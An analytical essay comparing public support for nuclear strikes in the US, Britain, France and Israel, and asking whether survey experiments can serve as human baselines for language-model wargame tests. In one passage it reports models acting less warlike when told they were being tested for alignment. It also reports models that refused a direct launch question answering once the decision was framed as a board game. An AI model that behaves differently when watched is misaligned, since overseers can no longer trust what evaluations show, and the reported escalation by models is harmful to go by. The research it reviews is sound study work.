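# Public Support for Nuclear Strikes Across Countries, and Which Public a Language Model Should Be Compared With

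## How nuclear survey experiments work, and why models are compared with people

In a nuclear survey experiment, researchers write a short scenario about a hypothetical war, randomly vary one or two details between respondents, and ask each person about a nuclear strike. They want to know how many people would back a strike, and what raises or lowers that number. Political scientists have run such experiments since at least 2011, first on Americans and later on people in Britain, France, Israel, India and other countries.

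More recently, researchers have begun to put language models through imagined nuclear crises. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a huge body of text and writes replies to what users type. Governments are adopting these programs for defence and policy work. Scale AI explains in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that the reason for testing them is to learn how they behave before anyone relies on them in real decisions.

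*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not strike back. In one version, the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of the English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Touchent did not test people, so we don't know how many would have launched after reading the same page of rules. Judging whether Sonnet's 40% is high or low by human standards requires a human baseline, meaning a group of people whose answers can be compared with the model's. Nuclear survey experiments are the obvious place to look for one.

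### One vignette, step by step

Researchers call the scenario a vignette. In a made-up example with made-up numbers, a terrorist group is building an atomic bomb in a laboratory deep under a mountain. The president's advisers offer two ways to destroy the laboratory, a conventional air strike and a nuclear strike. A thousand adults take the survey, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to version A or version B with equal chance. The wording is identical except that the conventional strike has a 90% chance of working in version A and a 45% chance in version B. The nuclear strike has a 90% chance in both.

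Because chance alone decides who reads what, the two groups of 500 should be alike in age, politics and temperament, give or take some luck. If they answer differently, the changed number is the likely reason. Say that 20% of the people who read version A would choose the nuclear strike over the conventional one, and 35% of those who read version B. The treatment effect, the change that the altered detail causes, is the difference between the two shares:

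treatment effect = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

The 15-point difference is an estimate, and chance could have made it too high or too low. Its standard error is the square root of (0.35 × 0.65 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500), or about 0.028, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 9.5 to 20.5 points. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence of an effect in this example, though its size is uncertain.

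Published experiments follow the same plan with better-written scenarios. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* describes one by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth, in which three nationally representative groups of Americans read mock Associated Press stories about a war with Iran. A researcher writing in Lawfare ran surveys in the United States and India and varied only the country that fired the weapon. Respondents were no less supportive when an ally or partner launched than when their own government did, and overall support ranged from 37% to 54%. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these figures may not hold for strikes on nuclear-armed countries.

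Asking people to choose between the two strikes measures preference. Many surveys also measure approval by asking whether people would approve or disapprove if the president ordered the nuclear strike. The two questions can produce different results, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Of 100 readers of version B, 35 would choose the nuclear strike and approve of it. Another 25 would choose the conventional strike but still approve if the president ordered the nuclear one, perhaps because they trust the advisers or think a country at war should back its leader. The remaining 40 would disapprove. Preference for the nuclear strike is therefore 35%, and approval is 60%.

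More people can also prefer a nuclear strike than approve of it. If the only alternative is a ground invasion that will kill 20,000 of their own country's soldiers, respondents may choose the strike as less bad and still disapprove of it. The share who prefer a strike therefore depends heavily on the alternative the researchers offer.

Most tests of language models make the model pick an action from a list, which is much closer to measuring preference than approval. If a model chooses a nuclear strike 40% of the time and 60% of the public approves of one, that doesn't show the model is more restrained, because the model and the public were asked different questions.

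### Taboo, consequences and the killing of civilians

Researchers vary effectiveness and casualties because they are trying to settle an argument about why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

One explanation, which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald did most to develop, is the nuclear taboo: the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, whatever the military advantage. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) identifies what makes the idea testable. If something is truly taboo, as cannibalism is, new information about costs and benefits should not easily change people's sense that it is wrong.

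The rival explanation is that leaders and publics avoid nuclear strikes because they judge that a strike would do their country more harm than good. It could bring retaliation, encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons, or turn allies away, and conventional weapons could usually achieve the same aim. On this view, restraint lasts as long as that judgment holds. Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino argued in *Atomic Aversion* that the American public largely reasons this way and has only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

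Noncombatant immunity is a separate principle that often gets mixed up with both. It is the rule that nobody may deliberately attack civilians in war, whatever the weapon. Burning down a city with ordinary incendiary bombs breaks it, but a nuclear strike on warships in the open ocean does not.

People who hold these views should answer a vignette in different ways:

| Change in the vignette | Someone who holds the taboo | Someone who weighs consequences | Someone who holds to noncombatant immunity |
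|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear strike becomes more effective | Still rejects it | Warms to it | Still rejects it if civilians are the target |
| The nuclear strike kills more civilians | Had already rejected it | Cools on it, if the deaths count as a cost | Turns against it, most of all if the deaths are the aim |
| A conventional strike would do the same damage | Objects to the nuclear strike far more | Sees little to choose between them | Sees little to choose between them |

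The first row most clearly separates taboo from calculation. The second is a less clear test, because people who weigh consequences may count foreign deaths among them. If they do, both they and believers in noncombatant immunity will be less likely to support the strike as the death toll rises. Strictly speaking, noncombatant immunity also forbids only deliberate attacks on noncombatants, so a respondent can believe in it and still accept many unintended deaths.

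These experiments also can't show whether a particular person holds a taboo, because they measure average support. In the mountain example, support rose by 15 points when the conventional strike became less reliable. For at least 15% of the public, then, opinion must depend on military advantage, and those people do not hold a taboo in the strict sense. The 65% who refused the nuclear strike even in version B might hold one, or they might have weighed the consequences and decided the strike still wasn't worth it. The experiment therefore sets an upper limit on how common the taboo is, but provides much less information about the lower limit.

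Researchers can use the same method on language models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war. Chupilkin set five features of the war to low or high in every possible combination. A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations, and high civilian deaths lowered it by 0.81. For 17 of the 20 models, success mattered more than any other feature. One would expect this pattern from someone who weighs consequences, including civilian deaths. The scenario did not mention nuclear weapons, so the results don't show what the models would do with a nuclear option.

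### What the model wargames found, and who played

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that looks dated now, but later studies still refer to it. In its simulations, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear actions made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of all actions. The rate was much higher, at about 7%, for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had been pretrained to predict text but had none of the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

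GPT-3.5 took nearly 600 actions per simulation in that scenario, so even 0.21% means an average of 1.2 nuclear actions in each simulated fortnight. We can't tell from the study whether that is a lot compared with what eight human governments would do, because no humans played.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human players with language models in a wargame about a fictional clash between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. They recruited 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams, and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams facing the same crisis. The researchers describe the human players as coming from a wide range of nationalities, with a bias towards the US perspective, but all of them played senior American officials advising an American president.

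The models and the experts agreed more than the study's reputation suggests. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the remaining actions, the models differed from the experts and from one another. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player on the simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. The aggressiveness score should be interpreted cautiously because it counts gathering foreign intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive. The list of actions contains no nuclear option, so this comparison doesn't show how often the experts would use nuclear weapons.

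In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two invented superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulates accidents escalated it to all-out war.

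GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. No humans played, and Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by comparison with the historical record, which has no nuclear use since 1945. Payne also writes that Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but they wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", which is a much weaker claim.

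The 95% in Payne's game should be read alongside the game's rules. Whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a human who wanted to win would also have had a reason to escalate. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, shows how much rules can matter. Under its early rules, an enemy base was hard to destroy by conventional force, and all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers halved the strength of the bases and made other changes, 28 of 36 matches (78%) ended that way. That is still most matches, but the rate fell by 22 points after the rules changed, so it does not depend only on the models.

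The newest large test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), looks much more like a survey. This joint project of Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with five possible answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, and together the two nuclear answers made up between 8% and 23% of responses, depending on the model. This combined share averaged 31% when North Korea was the country deciding and 10% when it was the United States.

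Jensen and colleagues liken their fixed answers to nuclear survey experiments on people. They list the lack of a human baseline as a limitation and suggest collecting expert answers to the same scenarios as a next step. Only one of the studies here had human players and, unlike some of the others, it gave them no nuclear option.

### A survey answer and a move in a game

Comparing a survey percentage with a wargame percentage does not fill that gap, because the two count different things.

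When 40% of survey respondents choose a nuclear strike, the percentage reflects disagreement among people, whereas a 40% launch rate across runs of Claude Sonnet shows how inconsistently one system answers the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

Games also give a player many chances to go nuclear. If the chance is 5% on each turn, and turns do not affect one another, the chance of going nuclear at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A survey respondent who answers a single question gets one chance, so comparing the 56% with a survey result would make a fairly cautious player look reckless.

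Survey respondents and wargame players also have different roles. A respondent is usually a citizen who judges what a leader has done or should do, with no opponent who will respond. A player is the leader or the leader's adviser, has orders to win or to protect something, and must deal with the other side's next move. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A wargame can therefore produce a launch rate for a model that would refuse to answer a survey question.

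Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the usual survey experiments rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context, and they based theirs on Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. People who approve a strike in a survey have not ordered one, and they may answer differently when a party or candidate they care about is involved. Models are at least as sensitive to the setting. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, their average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Human respondents always know that they are taking a survey, but a model may not have been told, and telling it can change its answer.

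The fairest comparison would give people and models the same vignette and the same question. Even then, no single number would represent the human answers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, and concludes that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war". Answers depended on the context, on how people think about risk, and on who they were. Most of what researchers know about that variation comes from the United States.

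## What makes Americans approve or reject a nuclear strike

Much of the American research builds on *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino. Respondents read about a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could bomb with nuclear or conventional weapons. The researchers varied how much better the nuclear weapon was at destroying the laboratory. Respondents were far more willing to use the nuclear weapon when its advantage was larger.

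Most of the people who still rejected a strike feared it would set a precedent, after which other countries might use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is reasoning about consequences, because they were worried about a future attack on their own side. But it also gives some support to the idea of a nuclear taboo. A strike can only set a precedent if it breaks a habit of not using nuclear weapons, and these respondents evidently thought that habit was worth keeping.

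This comparison varies military advantage, so it can measure how much that advantage affects support for a nuclear strike. It can't show how much Americans care about foreign civilians, or how many civilians they would kill to protect American soldiers. To find that out, Sagan and Valentino had to describe a war in which protecting either group meant more deaths in the other.

### An invasion or a bombed city

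They took the dilemma from 1945. Americans have become much less supportive of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and some scholars had read the change as a sign that the nuclear taboo was taking hold. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that in November 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7% wished that President Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015 those shares had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%, while 31.6% favoured demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area and 14.4% opposed any use.

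The size of this fall depends on the question. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* puts support for Truman's decision at 85% just after the war and 45% in 2015. In the same year, only 31% backed using both bombs or more when a demonstration was among the choices. Some people apparently endorse Truman's decision only when no alternative is mentioned.

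Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, criticized polls about Japan for not making people choose between atomic bombs and an invasion, as the US government believed it had to. In July 2015, they gave a representative sample of Americans a modern version of that choice. In their scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can continue a ground invasion, which is expected to kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb a major Iranian city and end the war.

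Sagan and Valentino had each respondent read one of four scenarios: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, a conventional attack that would kill 100,000, or the smaller nuclear strike with a peace deal added as a third choice. They measured both whether respondents preferred the attack and whether they approved of it.

When Americans could choose only between the invasion and the smaller nuclear strike, 56% preferred the strike. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, the two researchers' later exchange with their critics, reports that the figure was 67% when the bombs were conventional and the death toll was the same. Only the weapon differed between these two versions, so the 11-point gap directly estimates how much support a strike loses by being nuclear. Fear of a precedent could explain some of the loss. Even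 if the nuclear taboo explained all of it, the taboo would have changed the answer of only about one American in nine. The taboo may be more common than that, because some of the people who rejected the conventional bombing might also have objected to nuclear weapons on principle, which this comparison could not detect.

Raising the civilian death toll from 100,000 to 2 million brought preference for the nuclear strike below half, but approval hardly changed. About 60% would have backed the president at either death toll, which Sagan described to Stanford News (2017) as the study's most shocking finding. The larger strike kills 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier it saves, and the smaller one kills five.

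At the higher toll, at least about a tenth of Americans would approve of a strike without preferring it. Americans therefore look more restrained when they make the decision themselves than when they judge someone else's decision.

### What the peace deal revealed

The peace deal imitated the terms on which Japan surrendered. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would lose all political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. With this option available, 41.1% of respondents chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike.

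When respondents could choose only between the strike and the invasion, 56% chose the strike and 44% the invasion. With a deal also available, about 40% chose the strike and, by subtraction, about 19% the invasion. If nobody moved between the strike and the invasion, more than half of the invasion's supporters would have taken the deal, but only 28% of the strike's supporters would have. These are rough estimates because the two sets of figures come from different respondents. Still, most supporters of the strike did not choose it for lack of a peaceful alternative.

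This result suggests that Americans don't reason only about what works, as they mostly seemed to in the Syrian laboratory experiment. The deal would have ended the war without the invasion or the bombing, yet 40% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 people. Sagan and Valentino concluded that something besides a comparison of American and Iranian lives must have influenced them. Preble calls it a hunger for vengeance and cites respondents' written reasons, including "Kill the cockroaches". Some respondents may have doubted that Iran would keep its word, or thought that leaving Khamenei any role would lead to another war, but given the written answers, such caution seems unlikely to explain the whole 40%.

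Respondents' other opinions also suggest that support for a strike is partly about punishment. People who approved of the death penalty for murder were more likely to support nuclear use against Iran, and so were Republicans and older people. Women were as willing as men, and in some versions more so. Experimenters cannot assign these traits at random, so the study shows who supports a strike but not whether these traits cause that support. A general taste for harsh measures, for example, could lead people to favor both executions and a nuclear strike.

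### How few soldiers are enough

Sagan and Valentino kept the American toll at 20,000 in every version, so their experiment shows that a majority will approve of bombing a city when that many soldiers are at stake, but not how much the number matters. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* tests a much lower toll. In one version of its mock news story, the invasion would kill only 100 more American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on the Iranian city of Mashhad would kill 100,000 civilians, or 1,000 for each soldier saved.

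Scientific American reports on experiments that vary how many American soldiers a nuclear strike would save. Support for a strike rose with that number, but it was fairly high even when the number was fairly low, according to Post, one of the researchers. Another version left out the soldiers. Respondents read only that the war had gone on for a while, that the public opposed it and that it was causing political tension. Some still wanted to end it with a nuclear weapon.

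Many respondents evidently did not weigh American lives against Iranian lives at a fixed ratio. Anyone who did should find a strike much less attractive when it saves 100 soldiers than when it saves 20,000. For some respondents, any threat to American troops seems to have been enough to support a strike, and a few supported one without it. In these experiments too, support for nuclear use rose steadily with approval of punitive domestic policies.

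Some respondents in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* who first chose nuclear use also switched away from it when the researchers asked a second time. A percentage from a single question doesn't show how many people would change their answers in this way.

### Asking about right and wrong first

The most direct challenge to the Iran study was *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020). Charli Carpenter, an expert on the laws of war, told UMass Amherst that the Iran study's finding "rang not quite true", given what researchers already knew about American attitudes. She and Alexander Montgomery, who studies nuclear proliferation, repeated one of the study's central questions and then changed how they asked it.

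Carpenter and Montgomery surveyed 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov. They asked about saturation bombing, the mass bombing of a whole city, and kept the original choice between killing 100,000 Iranian civilians and losing 20,000 American soldiers. With the original wording, 57% preferred the bombing, compared with the 67% who had preferred conventional bombing in 2015. They surveyed different people a few years later, so nobody can say whether opinion had changed. But a ten-point difference between two surveys asking much the same question suggests that none of these percentages should be treated as exact.

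*Americans to Trump*, the researchers' own account of the results on OpenGlobalRights, describes three changes to the original design. The first asked respondents how far they agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians intentionally and directly, and then had them choose between the strike and the ground war. Support for the strike fell to 46%. The added question only made respondents think about a principle that most of them already held, without giving them new facts about the war.

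The same result shows how weak the principle was. About 80% agreed that targeting civilians is wrong, yet 46% went on to choose the strike. Even if everyone in the remaining 20% chose it, at least a quarter of the group must have chosen it moments after agreeing that attacking civilians is wrong. So Carpenter and Montgomery are right that the norm changes minds, and Sagan and Valentino are right that people easily set it aside.

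The second departure was a question about the law. Four in five respondents knew that targeting civilians is a war crime, and 45% of them preferred the strike, compared with 72% of those who got the law wrong. This 27-point gap is larger than the effect of the ethics question, but it is weaker evidence of an effect because the researchers did not control who knew the law. Those who knew it may also have been better educated or less hawkish, and people who favored the strike may have persuaded themselves that it was legal.

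In the third, the researchers dropped the two options and asked one group to say in their own words what they would do as president. Only 34% said they would strike the city. Nearly half rejected both original options. They wanted to withdraw, negotiate or bomb only military targets, and some said they would never have got into the war.

OpenGlobalRights presents the drop from 57% to 34% as a sign that forced choices exaggerate support for war crimes, which is true if the question is how many Americans would bomb the city when not limited to two options. But if nearly half refused both options, the 34% who would strike were roughly two-thirds of those willing to choose between the soldiers and the city, which makes that group about as ready to bomb as respondents in the original study. The open question lowers support by letting people avoid the choice, and there is little sign that they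 judged it differently.

Which figure is more realistic depends on what a real crisis would be like. Carpenter and Montgomery expect that a public debate about bombing civilians would focus heavily on law and morality, and that a majority would end up opposed. This is plausible, but the ethics question prompted people to consider only the strongest argument against the strike, while in a real debate they would also hear a president arguing for it and news of dead American soldiers.

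Sagan and Valentino did not treat the new results as conclusive. In the exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, they say that they had found the original levels of support deeply troubling and had proposed research into what might weaken the instinct to support a strike. An ethics question that lowers support by 11 points is a good candidate. On the evidence so far, the two teams disagree more about which answer reflects Americans' real opinion than about how Americans answer.

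The surveys may also affect the people who take them. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found that asking Americans their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war, and that telling them about earlier findings could increase support for such crimes. Some of the support in these experiments may come from the questionnaire itself, since a respondent who sees bombing a city on a list of options may reasonably conclude that it is legitimate.

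### Picturing the harm

The political scientists Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells suspected that support for nuclear strikes stays high because a death toll of 100,000 gives readers little idea of what a nuclear explosion does to people. They argue that without vivid information about the consequences, people can't imagine what a leader's decision to launch would mean. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises their research, which found that support drops once Americans are aware of the specific harm. World BEYOND War campaigns to abolish war, so the result suits its cause, but it also fits Carpenter and Montgomery's finding. In both studies, support fell when the researchers brought to mind something that the original story left in the background.

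Vivid detail may reduce support by awakening the nuclear taboo, a moral revulsion that people already feel towards nuclear weapons. It may also just give people a more accurate idea of the harm, in which case those who weigh consequences would change their answers too. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to describe the victims of a conventional bombing as vividly and see whether support for that bombing fell by as much.

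Both criticisms concern how the researchers posed the question. *Nuclear Shibboleths* goes further and argues that this survey research as a whole has theoretical problems that limit what it can teach about why countries have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The objection is serious for anyone trying to explain that restraint, but it matters less for measuring what share of people choose a strike after reading a particular scenario.

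### A different enemy, or a different start to the war

Americans may be unusually quick to feel anger toward Iran. In a 2013 Gallup survey, nine in ten Americans viewed it unfavourably, making it the least-liked country on a list that included North Korea. Iran had also started the war in the vignette. Preble suspected that this mattered a great deal, and that Americans would be less willing to support a nuclear attack if the United States had struck first.

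In 2019, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino published *What Do Americans Really Think about Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?*, a survey about a country with nuclear weapons of its own. They described the findings in the subtitle as both reassuring and disturbing. In a passage quoted by OpenGlobalRights, they again reported that Americans had little aversion to nuclear weapons and were shockingly ready to back attacks that kill an enemy's civilians. Dislike of Iran therefore can't be the whole explanation for this support. Carpenter and Montgomery object that this survey, like the first, did not mention the Geneva Conventions before asking people for a preference.

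The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,133 American adult citizens between 2 and 8 March and asked whether they approved of the US attacks, but approval of air strikes is weak evidence of whether the same people would accept a nuclear one. The 56% from 2015 can't be taken as a forecast of how Americans would answer in this war either. Sagan and Valentino's respondents were reacting to a hypothetical Iranian attack and more than 10,000 American deaths, whereas in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked first.

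### From one in three to two in three

Put side by side, the American figures cover a wide range. All but the first row ask about the same imaginary war.

| What Americans were asked | Source of the figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States should use nuclear weapons, with no scenario | Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2010 | 57% only after a nuclear attack, 20% never |
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000, or invasion | Sagan and Valentino | 56% prefer the strike |
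| The same, with a peace deal as a third choice | Sagan and Valentino | 40% prefer the strike |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million, or invasion | Sagan and Valentino | Under 50% prefer the strike |
| Whether they would back the president for ordering either nuclear strike | Sagan and Valentino | About 60% approve |
| Conventional bombing killing 100,000, or invasion | Sagan and Valentino | 67% prefer the bombing |
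| Saturation bombing killing 100,000, or continued ground war | Carpenter and Montgomery | 57% prefer the bombing |
| The same, after a question about ethics | Carpenter and Montgomery | 46% prefer the bombing |
| What they would do as president, in their own words | Carpenter and Montgomery | 34% would bomb the city |

The first row comes from Westberg's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a commentary on the 2017 study. Taken at face value, it means that 77% of Americans ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Five years later, a majority chose to use them first against a country that had none. People probably endorse a general rule when nothing is at stake and set it aside when the scenario is a war in which 20,000 soldiers will otherwise die. A large change in opinion over those five years is possible but unlikely.

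In surveys of Americans using the Iran scenario, 40% to 56% preferred a nuclear strike, and approval reached about 60%. When conventional attacks are included, the share who would bomb the city ranged from 34% to 67%. At both ends of that wider range, respondents were told the attack would kill 100,000 civilians. The share varied with the weapon, the other options on offer, and what the researchers had asked people to think about beforehand.

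There is no single American rate of support for nuclear strikes. If half of a group of language models chose the smaller strike, the group would seem more restrained than Americans who could choose only between bombing and invading, and more aggressive than Americans who could also make peace. In 2017 it was unclear whether this pattern was peculiar to Americans, and Westberg stressed that no comparable study existed for any other country.

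## The same questions in the United States, Britain, France and Israel

Some scholars had argued that Americans were an outlier, and that other Western democracies had more fully accepted both the nuclear taboo and the ban on deliberately killing civilians. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) provided the missing comparison, reporting the results of one experiment run in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Janina Dill, an Oxford scholar of the ethics of war, had joined Sagan and Valentino for the study.

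The idea that Europeans would be more reluctant dates back to at least 1950. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, quotes NSC-68, an American strategy paper from that year. NSC-68 predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that the war was just. It expected such doubts to be proportionately more common abroad, "particularly in Western Europe". Seventy years later, Dill and colleagues found more reluctance in Britain but not in France.

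| Result | Israel | United States | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for nuclear use and for targeting civilians, compared with the other countries | Highest in many scenarios | About the same as in France | About the same as in the United States | Consistently lowest |
| Willingness to use nuclear weapons when they work better than conventional ones | A majority or close to it | A majority or close to it | A majority or close to it | A majority or close to it |
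| Effect of more unintended civilian deaths | Support falls | Support falls | Support falls | Support falls |

Support for a nuclear strike differs among the four countries, but the same factors raise and lower it in all four. Even in Britain, where support is lowest, about half of the public would accept a nuclear strike that had a clear military advantage.

Each public judged a strike by its own government, which was possible because all four countries have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never officially confirmed that it does. The researchers could instead have asked everyone about an American strike, but then only the Americans would have been judging their own leaders. The Schwartz surveys described in Lawfare suggest that whose strike respondents judged might have mattered less than one would think. Respondents supported a strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their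 own government, and were less supportive when the attacker was neither. But Schwartz surveyed only Americans and Indians, and Israelis or the French may not trust their allies as much.

### Where the taboo could still be hiding

Dill and colleagues conclude that categorical prohibitions, meaning rules that hold whatever the consequences, have little effect on public opinion in any of the four countries. As in the mountain example, the evidence supports this only for the people whose answers changed with the scenario. About half of Britons would not support even the more effective strike, and some of them may be refusing on principle.

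In 2019, the same three researchers reported that people in these four countries, on average, found chemical nerve agents more terrifying than nuclear weapons. This doesn't refute a strong nuclear taboo, because terror is not the same as moral disapproval. But it makes one a little harder to believe in, because it suggests that people don't see nuclear weapons as a separate category, and one might expect them to if they thought using these weapons was uniquely forbidden.

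The scenarios also gave people fewer reasons to refuse than a war between nuclear powers would. Schwartz points out that the public should be more willing to support a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons, because that country can't retaliate with one. The same applies to a terrorist group that doesn't yet have a bomb. Near-majority support for striking such an enemy therefore doesn't show that Britons or Israelis would accept a nuclear exchange with Russia.

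### A hundred thousand lives for three thousand

Almost a third of respondents were willing to kill 100,000 foreign civilians to prevent a terrorist attack that would kill an estimated 3,000 civilians in their own country. This figure comes from the Belfer Center's *Public Opinion on the Nuclear Taboo and Non-Combatant Immunity Norms*, the abstract of a seminar that Sagan gave at Harvard about the same research.

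That is about 33 foreign deaths for each compatriot saved. Suppose that a person decides purely by weighing lives and counts one compatriot as equal to *w* foreigners. This person should accept the trade only if

3,000 × *w* > 100,000, so *w* > 33.3

On this reasoning, almost a third of people put the value of a compatriot at more than 33 foreigners.

The Iran experiment makes that hard to accept as a full explanation. The larger strike there killed 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier it saved, so by the same reasoning, approving of it requires *w* to be above 100, and fewer people should have done so. Yet about 60% of Americans approved. The 60% measures approval, and most people in the four-country study were not American, which may explain part of the difference. But the gap is very large and the opposite of what the reasoning predicts. A likelier reason is that in that scenario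 Iran had started the war and killed thousands of Americans, while civilians who live near terrorists have done nothing. If so, people's answers depend on who the victims are and what their country has done, as well as on how many die.

The "almost a third" is also an average across four publics that differ. To take made-up numbers, an average of 32% across equal samples could come from 42% in Israel, 32% each in France and the United States, and 22% in Britain. The pooled figure therefore should not be used as the British or the Israeli one.

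### Country against scenario

The same abstract allows a very rough comparison of how much the scenario matters and how much the country does. A majority or near majority would support nuclear use when it was more effective and killed few foreign civilians, and almost a third would support it when it killed 100,000. Support probably falls by at least 15 points between the two scenarios. They may differ in more than the death toll, so the deaths may not explain the whole fall.

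The French and American publics were roughly equally hawkish, so nationality doesn't seem to make a difference that large between them. Support in Britain is lower, but still near half in the favorable case. A Briton who reads about an effective strike with few deaths is therefore probably more likely to support it than an American who reads that 100,000 civilians will die. The gap between Britain and Israel, the least and most supportive countries, is the most likely to match the effect of the scenario.

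It is much harder to say whether the publics differ in how strongly they react to a change in the scenario. Imagine that each country has 1,000 respondents, split evenly among four versions. With 250 people per version and support near 50%, chance alone creates the following margins of error:

| What the researchers want to estimate | Groups compared | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Support in one country, one version | 1 | ±6 points |
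| Gap between two countries in the same version | 2 | ±9 points |
| Difference between two countries' treatment effects | 4 | ±12 points |

If a higher death toll reduced support by 20 points in one country and by 10 in another, a study of this size could not reliably detect the difference. The safest reading of Dill and colleagues' claim that all four publics follow the same logic is that support moves in the same direction in each country, though not necessarily by the same amount.

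### Why Israelis and Britons answer differently

The researchers' main explanation is compatriot partiality, the extent to which people prioritize sparing their own civilians over foreign ones. According to the seminar abstract, it plays a key role in explaining the differences between countries. The claim in the published article's abstract is more careful, that partiality and retributiveness (a desire to see wrongdoers punished) "help explain individual-level variation in attitudes".

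These are different claims, and the second can be true without the first. Partiality might predict which Israelis support a strike and which Britons do, while the average Israeli and the average Briton are equally partial. In that case it would explain nothing about the gap between them. To explain a gap between countries, a trait has to affect support and also be more common in one country:

explained gap = (effect of one more point of partiality) × (difference in average partiality)

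Suppose partiality is scored from 0 to 10, and each extra point goes with 4 percentage points more support. If one country averages 7 and the other 5, the difference in partiality accounts for 4 × 2 = 8 percentage points of the gap in support. If the whole gap is 12 points, something else has to account for the other 4.

Even a good fit would leave two problems. As with Americans' support for the death penalty, something else, such as fear, might explain both partiality and support for a strike. The explanation also comes close to restating the result, since a person who says that compatriots matter far more than foreigners has nearly answered a question about killing foreigners to save compatriots. It would still be unclear why Israelis might be more partial than Britons. Possible reasons include their history, recent attacks or military service.

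Retributiveness does not fit well with the idea that people reason from consequences, because someone who wants an enemy punished may support a strike that achieves little. Even if many individuals have this motive, average support can still follow a consequentialist pattern, rising when the strike works better and falling when it kills more people. Schwartz goes further and argues that people often see violence on behalf of their own group as virtuous. On this view, respondents who back the strike think it is moral to protect their compatriots, and are not setting morality aside for advantage.

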